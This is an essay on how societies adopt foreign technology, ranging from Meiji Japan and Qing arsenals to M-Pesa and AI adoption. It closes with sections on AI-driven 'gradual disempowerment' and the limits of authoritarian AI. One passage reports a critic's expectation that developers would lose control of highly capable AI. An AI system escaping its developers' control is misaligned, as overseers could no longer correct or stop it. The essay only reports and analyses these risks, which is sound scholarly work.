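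Japan wrote new legal codes partly to persuade Western governments to give up their treaty privileges. A French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, drafted a criminal code that took effect in 1882. He also drafted most of a civil code, but parliament postponed it in 1892 after critics said it would destroy the Japanese family. The civil code that took effect in 1898 borrowed heavily from German drafts but preserved the authority of household heads. According to research on the transplant effect, imported law tends to work when a country adapts it before adopting it, as Japan did.

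### Putting the Industrial Revolution into Japanese

A technical book can teach people an adviser never meets, provided they read its language. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

Japan's first modern cotton mill shows how slow it could be to learn from foreign technical books. In the 1850s a feudal lord showed his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book about cotton spinning. Ishikawa read Dutch but no English, so the lord had the book translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

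Japanese also lacked words for most of the new machines. If each translator invented his own, readers of one book could not follow the next. A government institute produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated people already knew, so a telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

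Japanese translators translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators they could trace for 1870–85 were government employees. They think private publishers were reluctant to publish translations because competitors could paraphrase them and sell the results.

To test whether this mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry could learn from British inventions by comparing the words in its English technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Suppose the patents use "spindle" 3 times, "engine" 4 times and "hearth" never, while a yarn manual uses them 4, 3 and 0 times. Multiplying the counts word by word and adding the results gives 24. Dividing by both lists' lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared counts, which is 5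 for each) gives a similarity of 0.96. A charcoal manual with counts of 0, 3 and 4 would score 0.48. The real scores use a huge vocabulary and are much lower, from 0.146 for yarn down to 0.007 for lead.

Between the early 1880s and 1905–10, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. Over 25 years, exports growing at 5% a year would become 3.4 times larger, while exports growing at 17% would become about 50 times larger, though such rates are easier to reach when starting from almost nothing. Juhász and colleagues found a similar but smaller link in places that spoke one of the four main technical languages, but none in other poor or Asian regions. In Japan, the link appeared only after about 1890, once the country had a large stock of technical books.

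The timing supports translation as an explanation, because most of the other Meiji reforms were in place by 1875, yet manufactures remained about a quarter of exports until 1883 before rising to around 60% by 1896. However, the sale of state factories and the end of a severe inflation also came in the 1880s. Seven of the ten highest-scoring industries make textiles or textile machinery, so anything else that helped Japanese textiles would look like an effect of translation. The score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries. Translation was probably important, but Juhász and colleagues themselves call technical knowledge a necessary, not sufficient, condition for industrialisation.

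### What China built

Chinese officials began the Self-Strengthening Movement in 1861 to master Western technology and rebuild the army. *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* (Bo, Liu and Zhou, 2022) reports that by 1894 they had set up 30 munitions factories and four shipyards, at a cost of at least 55 million taels of silver (a tael was about 36 grams). This was about 3.5% of government spending in the period. The central government had no overall plan, so whether a province got an arsenal depended largely on whether its governor favoured Western learning.

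The largest was the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) describes how Li Hongzhang, the provincial governor, created it in 1865 by buying an American machine shop and keeping its 600 workers. It made rifles, cannon and warships, and its translation department published more than 100 Western books. But teachers at the arsenal's language school avoided those translations and drilled pupils in the formal essays required for the civil service examinations, which were still the surest route to a good career.

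Qing China, like Japan, hired foreigners in order to replace them. The Fuzhou Navy Yard began in 1866 with French engineers and a plan to do without them after five years. It more or less kept to that plan, running without foreign technicians from 1874 until 1897, and it sent its best graduates to study in England and France.

The Fuzhou shipyard launched 15 ships between 1869 and early 1874, but completed only 19 in the next 23 years as officials lost interest and funds ran short. Meanwhile European yards moved from wood to steel and to more efficient engines. Without the money to learn these newer methods, Fuzhou got limited use from the skills it had already acquired.

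Other modern businesses operated under a system called "officially supervised and merchant operated". The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, founded in 1872, received 2.15 million taels in government loans and was the country's largest shipping firm by 1876. But merchants who wanted to work without an official patron had little protection. Ma reports that private modern industry had no legal status before 1895, and that local officials repeatedly harassed the few mechanised silk mills in Shanghai.

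The arsenals depended on customs duties and on the *lijin*, a tax on goods moving within China. Fujian and two neighbouring provinces were supposed to pay for the Fuzhou yard and receive naval protection in return, so its fleet had regional backers instead of national ones. In August 1884 a French squadron attacked the fleet at anchor, and no other Chinese fleet came to help. The French sank nine of 11 Qing ships, according to The China Project's *China’s ‘southern disaster’* (2023).

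### Was self-strengthening a failure?

Most historians used to say that Japan absorbed Western technology faster than China, largely because Japan destroyed China's northern fleet in the war of 1894–95. Elman thinks they wrongly judged the preceding thirty years by that defeat. The Jiangnan Arsenal built a warship with 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns in 1872. Yokosuka, Japan's leading dockyard, still had nothing to match it in 1887–88, when its largest wooden warships had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. The Fuzhou yard also spent roughly twice as much in its early years as Yokosuka did. Elman notes in *China and the World History of Science* that before the war, many observers thought China's forces were superior, if only in numbers.

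China may have lost the war more because of poor organisation than inferior machinery. By 1894 Japan's ships were newer and faster, and its sailors were better trained. The historian Allen Fung found that China's land troops were well equipped early in the war but less well trained than the Japanese, and outnumbered in the major battles.

Elman's comparison is convincing about the shipyards, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because a yard with foreign supervisors can build a fine warship in a country where hardly anyone else knows how to make a boiler. A study that Juhász and colleagues cite found that by 1910 Japanese cotton-weaving mills produced 98% as much per unit of capital as British mills, while Chinese mills produced 66%.

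Bo and colleagues tested whether the arsenals' skills spread and found that the number of new civilian firms rose by 33.4% in counties that received a munitions factory, compared with other counties. But the increase was small until the 1890s, when the government lifted its restrictions on private and foreign firms. In 1933, counties where the movement had invested 1% more had about 0.6% more industrial output. To check that officials hadn't just picked promising places, Bo and colleagues used letters about Western technology that the movement's main advocate had exchanged with governors beforehand. Governors who had exchanged more of these letters got more investment, and the estimated effect on output stayed about the same.

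The arsenals therefore seem to have taught people useful skills that the law then prevented them from using. The law changed partly because Japan defeated China. In the peace treaty of 1895, Japan forced China to let foreigners open factories in its treaty ports, and the Qing government then relaxed its rules for Chinese entrepreneurs. Even so, the gains stayed near the old arsenals, and in 1933 industry still produced only about 3% of China's national income.

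### Silk in Japan and the Lower Yangzi

Ma compares silk farming in Japan and the Lower Yangzi, China's most advanced region, whose climate, population and style of farming were similar to Japan's. In 1873 China exported three times as much raw silk as Japan. Japan had overtaken China by 1905, and by 1930 it exported three times as much.

Japan and China differed early on in how they learned about Western technology. In 1873 a Japanese silk expert, Nagaatsu Sasaki, spent a month at a new research institute in Gorizia, then a centre of European silk science, and brought home microscopes for detecting silkworm disease. In 1899 China's Jiangnan Arsenal translated an Italian silk manual from the 1810s. An Englishman explained the text aloud and two Chinese writers put it into classical Chinese, but none of the three was a silk specialist.

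The largest gains came from hybrid silkworms, which Japanese scientists developed in the early 1910s. Crossing two pure strains gives unusually productive offspring, but the advantage doesn't carry over reliably to the next generation. Farmers therefore need new eggs every year from breeders who maintain the pure strains, and the breeders need laboratories and a way to reach farmers. Japan had both, and by 1923 its entire spring crop was hybrid. In 1900 a gram of eggs had produced about the same weight of cocoons in Japan and the Lower Yangzi, but by 1927 the Lower Yangzi's yield was half of Japan's.

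This gap opened after 1900, so it is better evidence about the delayed benefits of Meiji research and schooling than about the Qing arsenals. The Lower Yangzi later recovered. After taking power in 1927, the new Nationalist government abolished the cocoon merchants' guild privileges and promoted better silkworm eggs. In Jiangsu province, the share of eggs bred by scientific methods rose from 5% to almost 100% within five to seven years. Chinese farmers evidently adopted new methods quickly once somebody offered them.

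### Size, money, ideology and the court

China's size may explain its low taxes. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that rulers of large countries can't watch their officials closely, so the officials take more for themselves. Suppose farmers will rebel if they lose more than 15% of their harvest. If officials in a small country pocket 2%, the ruler can tax 13%, but if officials in a large country pocket 8%, he can tax only 7%.

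Size may also have affected how each country reacted to Western powers. In *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) argue that foreign threats gave small states a clear reason to centralise but placed conflicting demands on large ones. In the mid-1870s, for example, Qing officials disagreed over whether to spend on coastal defence or on reconquering Xinjiang in the far northwest. The court put much of its money into the Xinjiang campaign, led by Zuo Zongtang, who had founded the Fuzhou yard. Japan had no comparable land frontier.

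Fiscal weakness explains China's lack of modern schools better than it explains the state of its early shipyards, because China spent more on shipyards than Japan did. It also doesn't directly explain the barriers to private factories, which would have cost little to remove. But Ma describes an indirect link. Qing officials couldn't tax trade efficiently themselves, so they relied on merchant guilds to collect commercial taxes, and the guilds used this position to protect their privileges.

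Ideology is harder to assess. Ma contrasts Japan's promise in 1868 to seek knowledge "throughout the world" with the Qing dynasty's return to Confucian orthodoxy. Yet Japanese reformers were steeped in Confucian ideas too. Sakuma Shozan's programme was "Eastern morality, Western technology", which many Qing officials would have endorsed. China's examination system, which lasted until 1905, probably did more harm than Confucian ideas themselves, because it rewarded the ablest young men for studying the classics instead of technology.

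The court also had reasons to be wary of strong reformers. The Qing rulers were Manchus, a small minority, and Chinese governors such as Li had built up their own armies during the Taiping war. Letting one of them control a national navy would have been risky. Chiculture, a Chinese history site, repeats the better-known charge that the Empress Dowager Cixi diverted naval funds to rebuild the Summer Palace. Any diversion may have delayed new ships, but the navy was already divided into regional fleets.

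A comparison of only two countries cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed. The recovery in silk is evidence against a deep cultural obstacle. It is weaker evidence against the argument about size, because the Nationalists' power was concentrated in the Lower Yangzi, so they in effect governed a much smaller country than the Qing had.

### Who chose, and who paid

Japan had a good deal of control over its modernisation, but most Japanese people had little. The unequal treaties kept Japan's tariffs low, so it couldn't protect new industries as the United States did. Foreigners remained outside the jurisdiction of Japanese courts until 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911.

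Within Japan, a small group of former samurai, mostly from two southwestern domains, chose the new taxes, conscription and compulsory schooling without consulting anyone else. In 1873 crowds in western Japan burned new schools and attacked officials. Farmers rose against the land tax in 1876, and the government cut the rate from 3% to 2.5% the next year. In 1884 the army put down a revolt by thousands of indebted farmers in Chichibu, a silk-producing district where silk prices had collapsed.

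Paying taxes did eventually give some people a say. When Japan held its first parliamentary election in 1890, only about 1% of the population could vote, mainly men who paid a substantial land tax. The members they elected spent much of the next few years trying to cut that tax. This fits the fiscal contract, though the vote excluded tenants, women and nearly everyone who worked in the silk mills.

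Japan also used its new strength against its neighbours. In 1876 it sent warships to make Korea sign an unequal treaty much like those it was trying to escape. After its war with China in 1894–95, it took Taiwan and an indemnity of 200 million taels, more than three times what the Qing had spent on all their arsenals and shipyards. The indemnity helped pay for more warships and a large steelworks. The silk trade also benefited from expansion. Ma notes that Japan's colonial business in Manchuria helped divert soybean cake, a fertiliser that Lower Yangzi farmers had long bought, to Japanese mulberry fields.

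## Can a society prosper with technology it did not invent?

Meiji Japan's silk mills used French methods, and nearly every economy since has relied mostly on technology invented elsewhere. In 1996 Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum estimated that every OECD country except the United States got more than half of its productivity growth from foreign ideas. If using foreign technology were enough to damage a society's agency, nearly every society would be damaged.

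A country can prosper with technology it did not invent, but it may gain less than the inventors do. Poor countries now get new technologies quickly but tend to use them less than rich countries do. How much control they have over a technology probably depends more on whether they can repair, change and replace it than on who invented it.

### Why people could skip the landline

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without passing through the older one, and mobile phones are the standard example. A landline company has to run a wire to every house and hope to recover the cost from monthly bills. A single mobile tower covers everyone within several kilometres, and customers buy their own handsets and pay for calls in advance, a few cents at a time. Phone companies could therefore make money in villages where landlines would never have been profitable.

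A country can skip an old technology only if the new one does the same job without it. A mobile phone carries a voice as well as a landline does, but no newer technology replaces roads for getting ten tonnes of maize to market cheaply. Solar panels can power a village's lamps and phone chargers without the national grid, but a small panel won't run a grain mill. Mobile phones also depend on both power and roads, since many rural towers run on diesel delivered by truck.

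In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) studied how phones affected fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Without phones, fishermen at sea couldn't find out prices on shore, so nearly all of them sold at their home beach. On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers left and dumped their sardines in the sea. At Chombala, 7 km up the coast, sardines cost 9.9 rupees a kilogram and 15 buyers went home without enough fish. Jensen calculates that the average boat that landed at Badagara missed out on as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) in profit.

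Mobile coverage spread along the coast from 1997 and reached 20 to 25 km out to sea. By 2001 more than 60% of boats used phones to arrange sales. Fishermen had been throwing away 5% to 8% of the daily catch, and this waste fell to zero after phones arrived. Their profits rose by 8% on average, while consumers paid 4% less. Critics have since questioned how often fishermen choose a market by phone. Traders had phones too, so the smaller price differences between markets don't show whether fishermen or traders were making the calls.

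The phones, which were invented elsewhere, also seem to have made Kerala's boat-building industry more productive. A World Bank blog post describes a follow-up study of the builders. The best boats lasted three or four years longer than the worst, but the most expensive boat cost only 15% more than the cheapest. Once fishermen began selling at other beaches, they learned about builders there. The better builders won customers and grew, and many of the worse ones closed.

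### How M-Pesa began

M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by text message, is the most famous case of leapfrogging, because it let people who had never had a bank account move money electronically. Africans were doing something similar before any company offered it. *Changing the Financial Landscape of Africa* (Batchelor, 2012) describes research from the early 2000s in which people in three African countries explained how they used prepaid airtime as money. A worker in the capital would buy a voucher and text the code to relatives in a village, who could sell it to a neighbour for cash. Batchelor's consultancy took the idea to British aid officials and to Vodafone, the British phone company. He is describing his own influence, so he may overstate it, but people had started trading airtime without his help.

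In *M-PESA*, Hughes and Lonie (2007) describe the project they ran at Vodafone to create a banking service for poor Kenyans. Hughes doubted that it could beat more profitable ideas in a contest for company funds. A British aid fund gave nearly £1 million, which Vodafone matched. The service was meant to help small borrowers repay their loans. Clients of Faulu, a Kenyan lender, met every week in groups of about 20 and handed their cash to a treasurer, who took it to the bank with other members as guards.

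The pilot started in October 2005 with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers. Faulu had trouble fitting the new system to its paper records, and its clients had less reason to come to meetings. But the clients found other uses for the system. Some businesses kept their takings in it overnight because the banks had closed. Travellers deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it when they arrived, and one woman sent her husband his bus fare home after a robbery. Vodafone and Safaricom, its Kenyan affiliate, dropped the loans and launched M-Pesa in March 2007 with the slogan "Send Money Home". About 1.2 million people joined in the first year, according to UKCDR's *Supporting Technological Innovation to Improve Financial Inclusion*.

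M-Pesa continued after its grant ended, unlike many donor projects. Shopkeepers and Safaricom earned money from the transactions, so they had a reason to keep it working, and the designers let users change its purpose.

At first, Kenyans ran M-Pesa but did not own it. A British firm wrote the software, and the main servers moved to Britain because Kenyan internet connections were too slow for the developers. Safaricom paid Vodafone 2% of its M-Pesa revenue in royalties, about 1.5 billion shillings (roughly $15 million) in one year, according to Techweez's *Safaricom and Vodacom Complete Acquisition of MPESA Brand from Vodafone* (2020).

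In 2020 Safaricom and its South African parent, Vodacom, bought the M-Pesa brand and took over product development and support (Vodafone, *Vodacom and Safaricom to accelerate M-Pesa expansion*, 2020). That work moved to Kenya, according to The EastAfrican's *Nairobi made M-Pesa brand's Africa home* (2020). Vodafone still controls Vodacom, so a good part of the profit still goes abroad. But Kenya went from testing a British product to managing its development in less than fifteen years.

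### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The best-known estimate comes from Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (*Science*, 2016). They surveyed Kenyan households five times between 2008 and 2014. They compared how households were living in 2014 if they had gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre of home between 2008 and 2010 with how households that had gained few or none were living. They argue that where agents set up in those early years had little to do with how well local people were already doing.

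By their estimate, M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day. It also led 185,000 women, many of them farmers, to make business or retail their main occupation. Relatives could send help quickly after a bad harvest or an illness, and people saved more. Households headed by women gained most, and among these, households that had gained six nearby agents consumed 18.5% more per person than those that had gained none.

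The benefit to women is better supported than the headline figure. When Suri and Jack measured the growth in each household's consumption instead of its 2014 level, the average effect disappeared, but households headed by women still gained. They had also lost track of 35% of their households outside Nairobi.

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, also object that nearly 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year, so many of the women who went into trade must have failed. That is probably true, but it weakens the estimate less than they suggest. Suri and Jack measured what households consumed several years after the agents arrived, so a family whose shop had failed by then would lower the average.

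Their point about displacement is stronger. A woman who opens a vegetable stall takes some customers from existing stalls. If the owners of those stalls live further from an agent, their losses make the comparison group poorer, which makes M-Pesa look better than it is.

Bateman and his colleagues also blame M-Pesa for rising debt, because it makes borrowing and online gambling very easy. M-Shwari, a loan and savings service that works through M-Pesa, had more than 15 million accounts when they wrote. It has charged 7.5% for a 30-day loan, which is 90% a year before compounding.

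Later evidence on these loans is mixed. In a 2021 paper, Suri, Jack and Prashant Bharadwaj compared people just above and just below M-Shwari's credit-score cutoff. Households that qualified for a loan were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback. But a survey published in 2018 by CGAP, a research group housed at the World Bank, found that about half of Kenya's digital borrowers had repaid late and 12% had defaulted. The loans seem to help many people through hard times but leave a minority in trouble. Kenyans could also set rules for a business that foreigners had helped to start. In late 2021, Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power to license digital lenders, some of which had been shaming late payers by phoning their relatives.

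### New technology arrives sooner, but poor countries use it less

Suri and Jack counted 411 million registered mobile money accounts worldwide at the end of 2015. By 2024 there were more than 2 billion, according to the GSMA, the phone operators' trade body, but people used only about a quarter of them in a given month. In Kenya, Safaricom reported about 36 million monthly active customers in early 2025.

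Counting which countries have a technology can hide how little some of them use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both when countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them, with data on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They fitted a curve to the spread of each technology in each country. If one country's curve for telephones has the same shape as another's but starts 20 years later, the 20-year gap is an adoption lag. If two curves start together but one levels off at half the height, that country uses telephones half as intensively. They adjust for the fact that people with lower incomes buy less of everything, so a lower curve doesn't simply reflect poverty.

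| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

(The last column converts Comin and Mestieri's logarithms into percentages.)

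Adoption lags have shrunk enormously, most of all in poor countries. Over the same two centuries, the gap in intensity of use has widened, although unevenly. For example, non-Western countries came closer to Western levels of use with the internet than with cars. They also did better with mobile phones than with the telephones these replaced, as one would hope from leapfrogging, but still reached only about half the Western level. That figure is partly a projection, because the data end before most Africans had a mobile phone.

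Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about 75% of this widening. The late arrival of technology in non-Western countries contributed most in the nineteenth century, and low use contributed most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, and something else, such as bad government, could have held back both technology and income.

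Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, suggests that knowledge is the missing factor. Companies usually learn what a new technology is good for by using the one before it. A shopkeeper who has kept accounts in a spreadsheet knows what she wants from accounting software, while one who has kept them in her head may not see the point of it. Comin therefore thinks that leapfrogging, or skipping the earlier technology, is "exceptional" and that people have oversold its potential.

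Firm surveys support Comin's idea. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (2022), a World Bank book by Xavier Cirera, Comin and Marcio Cruz, reports how firms in eleven countries, from Malawi to South Korea, did everyday jobs such as keeping accounts and paying suppliers. Most firms in the poorer countries still relied on basic methods, and leapfrogging was rare. Comin helped run the surveys, so they are not an independent test of his idea, but they directly measure what firms use.

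M-Pesa fits his explanation better than one might expect. Its customers skipped bank accounts, but they had already sent money by bus, traded airtime and learned to text. In the pilot, borrowers who were used to mobile phones learned M-Pesa quickly, but the others first had to learn what a phone menu was.

### Using, maintaining, adapting and producing

People can use a technology, maintain it, adapt it or produce it, and these abilities don't always go together. Villagers with a donated handpump use it every day until it breaks, and then have no water if nobody nearby can fix it. The ability to maintain a technology determines whether people can go on living as they do without outside help.

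Adapting a technology gives people more say in their direction, because they can use it for their own purposes instead of the designer's. Kenyan borrowers, for example, turned a loan-repayment system into a way of supporting their parents. Japanese mill owners rebuilt French silk machinery in wood, and technical translation later gave many more people the knowledge to make such changes.

Producing a technology matters less for a society's agency than national pride leads people to believe. New Zealand has given up very little control by not making cars. Its last car assembly plants closed in 1998, but New Zealanders still drive everywhere, their mechanics can repair the cars, and their parliament decides which ones are safe and clean enough to import. If Japanese manufacturers raised their prices too far, New Zealand could buy from Korea or Germany.

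Producing a technology matters more when only one or two suppliers sell it, because they can set the terms or stop selling. It also matters when making something teaches skills that people use elsewhere, which is why economists worry when Dutch disease closes factories. But no country can produce everything it uses, and a small one can produce only a fraction. For most technologies, a society that can maintain and adapt what it imports, and can choose between sellers, seems to have most of the agency that matters. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured agency separately for each of these abilities.

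### AI use in 2026

AI is the newest technology that many countries have adopted without producing, and the adoption lag for ordinary users has almost vanished. Indians could use ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. By early 2026 about 100 million of them used it every week, making India OpenAI's second-largest market, according to ORF (2026), an Indian think tank. That is still only about 7% of the population.

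The gap in AI use also looks familiar. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North had used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Microsoft sells AI and bases these estimates partly on data from its own products, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact levels.

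The countries that use AI most heavily are not its main producers. Microsoft put use at 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore, but only 28% in the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models. ORF reports that the United States received about 83% of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. India's public AI programme has a budget of $1.25 billion over five years, about 0.4% of private investment in American AI in 2025.

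India has people who understand the technology. It produces 7.6% of the world's AI research papers, slightly more than the United States, but far fewer notable models. Skills like these are more useful for adapting AI than for competing with the largest developers. ORF expects countries outside the main centres to turn increasingly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. With enough chips, an Indian company could retrain one to answer farmers' questions in Marathi and keep running its copy even if the original developer went out of business.

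## How far do these cases carry over to abundance produced by AI?

In 2026 most people who use AI at work still do the job themselves. Several writers worry about a later stage, in which AI systems do nearly all the work and governments live on the profits, much as Kuwait's lives on oil. The oil cases partly support this worry. Oil money has probably helped some autocracies last longer, but people in several of those countries live well, and none of their rulers has ever managed without human officials and soldiers. There is therefore no precedent to confirm or refute the most alarming part of the argument, that AI could let rulers do without them.

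### Why AI might make every country an oil state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their people fairly well largely because they need them. A government needs workers to tax, so it has a reason to educate them. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot at a crowd. It also needs officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems produce the taxable income, guard the streets and draft the rulings, all three needs shrink at once. People might still vote and live comfortably, but their government would lose little by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and point to rentier states as a milder example that already exists.

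Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. If AI did everyone's job, people would no longer bring in money. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse because AI, unlike oil, won't run out. The prospect of oil running out gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to train its citizens for something else.

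Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, made the comparison with AI in *Foreign Policy* in 2026. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun discusses his article alongside figures for Qatar, where oil and gas provide about 80% of government revenue but only 2% of jobs, most of which go to foreigners. AI companies could also earn a great deal while employing very few people.

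The Chinese sociologist Sun Liping applied the argument to universal basic income in a July 2026 essay. He argues that the money would come from machines rather than people's work, that the government would pay citizens instead of taxing them, and that the payments would buy obedience. He calls such a society the ultimate rentier state. His claim about obedience is the weakest, because people in Ghana and Uganda were as willing to demand scrutiny of oil money as of taxes. A basic income might not keep people quiet, but it could still leave the government freer to ignore them.

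These arguments all assume that AI will do nearly every job more cheaply than a person can. If plenty of work remains that only people can do, people will keep earning wages and paying income tax, and most of the comparison with oil fails.

### A school that never pays for itself

In the earlier example, schools that cost 100 raised pupils' lifetime earnings by 400. An oil-funded ruler who taxed very little lost money on them, but he could have made a profit by raising the tax rate above 25%.

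Suppose AI does most jobs so cheaply that schooling which costs the state 100 adds only 40 to what the pupils earn. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back 12 and loses 88. It would have to tax at 250% to break even, which is impossible. This is true however honest the government is. If 100 spent on a data centre brings in 400 of taxable profit, the treasury gets back 120 at the same rate, so it has a financial reason to fund the data centre instead. Drago and Laine therefore aren't reassured by the idea that parents will always want human teachers, because they doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

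But governments pay for many things that bring in no revenue. Rich democracies spend about 8% of national income on public pensions, although most retired people no longer earn wages. Pensioners vote, and everyone else expects to be old one day. So votes can protect people whose work the state doesn't need, at least while they are a minority with working relatives. No democracy has yet had nearly its whole population in that position.

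The Gulf states, with their many schools and weak results, suggest a less dramatic outcome than closed schools.

### How much can oil tell us?

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, criticised Drago and Laine for relying on the resource curse. He doesn't believe the standard story about it, and he thinks Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Drago replied by citing the political scientist Terry Karl, who argued in 1997 that a state's sources of revenue shape the institutions it builds. He also cited Miguel Centeno's account of nineteenth-century Peru, where income from guano (seabird droppings sold as fertiliser) let the government abolish a head tax in 1855 and put off modernising its finances.

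Drago noted that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, which shows only that it is influential. Lermen is right about Congo. Drago and Laine mention its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but untapped minerals earn no rent, and they quote the World Bank blaming conflict and authoritarian rule for the country's crisis. They also list Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but put oil at about 30% of its state revenue. The better studies of oil support only the narrower claim about existing autocracies. They give a reason to take the incentive seriously, but they don't show that governments with unearned income generally neglect their people.

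Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) greatly exaggerate when they write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela comes closest, after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32.

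Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per 1,000 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share their rents when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion.

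If rulers share wealth because they are afraid, much depends on whether a ruler with advanced AI would still have anything to fear. Drago and Laine think he wouldn't, because AI could detect nearly every plot and drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who shares his wealth out of fear can always go back to repression.

Lermen also thinks the scenario is unlikely, because AI that could run a whole economy would already be able to build weapons, and he expects developers to lose control of it. The reply was that if they don't lose control at once, people would still have to live with states that had little need for them. Evidence from oil states can't settle this disagreement, because oil can't act on its own.

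### Can a ruler do without people?

Autocrats have always depended on subordinates they can't fully trust. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay based on joint work with the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how AI could help them watch or replace these people. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. But the essay argues that a ruler who automates his state comes to depend on the engineers who maintain it. They can delay or hide a warning, and he has no way to check their work. Russia already treats such people carefully. After many IT workers fled in 2022, it offered workers in the industry military deferments and subsidised mortgages.

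Officials can also resist being monitored. A Chinese system called Zero Trust cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Surveillance of the public has a different weakness. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting dissent must trade false alarms against missed threats. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are plotting against the government. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 900 plotters and 9,990 innocent people. Arresting everyone flagged would give about 11 innocent people a new grievance for every plotter caught. If the police set a higher threshold, the system might flag only 0.1% of innocent people but miss half of the plotters, leaving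 500 free.

A ruler also needs people to make arrests, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey. Even so, PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that surveillance has already made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

Better technology would weaken all of these limits. Fewer errors would ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, and armed robots wouldn't refuse to fire. AI could therefore be worse than oil, because it could do the work of officials and soldiers, while oil revenue can only pay people to do it.

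### The UAE's plan for AI agents

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government services would run on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "will become our executive partner". Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that the cabinet approved a detailed strategy in November. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees and at least halve the time government operations take.

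The 50% target could mean a large change or a small one, depending on what it counts. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, says it is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

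If AI agents take over half the work, the UAE will have to move the citizens it employs into other jobs, dismiss them or pay them to do less. So far it has promised training, and it can afford to keep them on. But citizens whose ministries don't need them have even less reason to become good at their jobs than the Kuwaiti employees whose skills worried Bryn Barnard.

The targets Gokulan lists also concern speed, accuracy, security and training. None measures whether a resident can find out why an agent rejected her application, or get a person to reconsider it.

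### Countries have neighbours, but humanity doesn't

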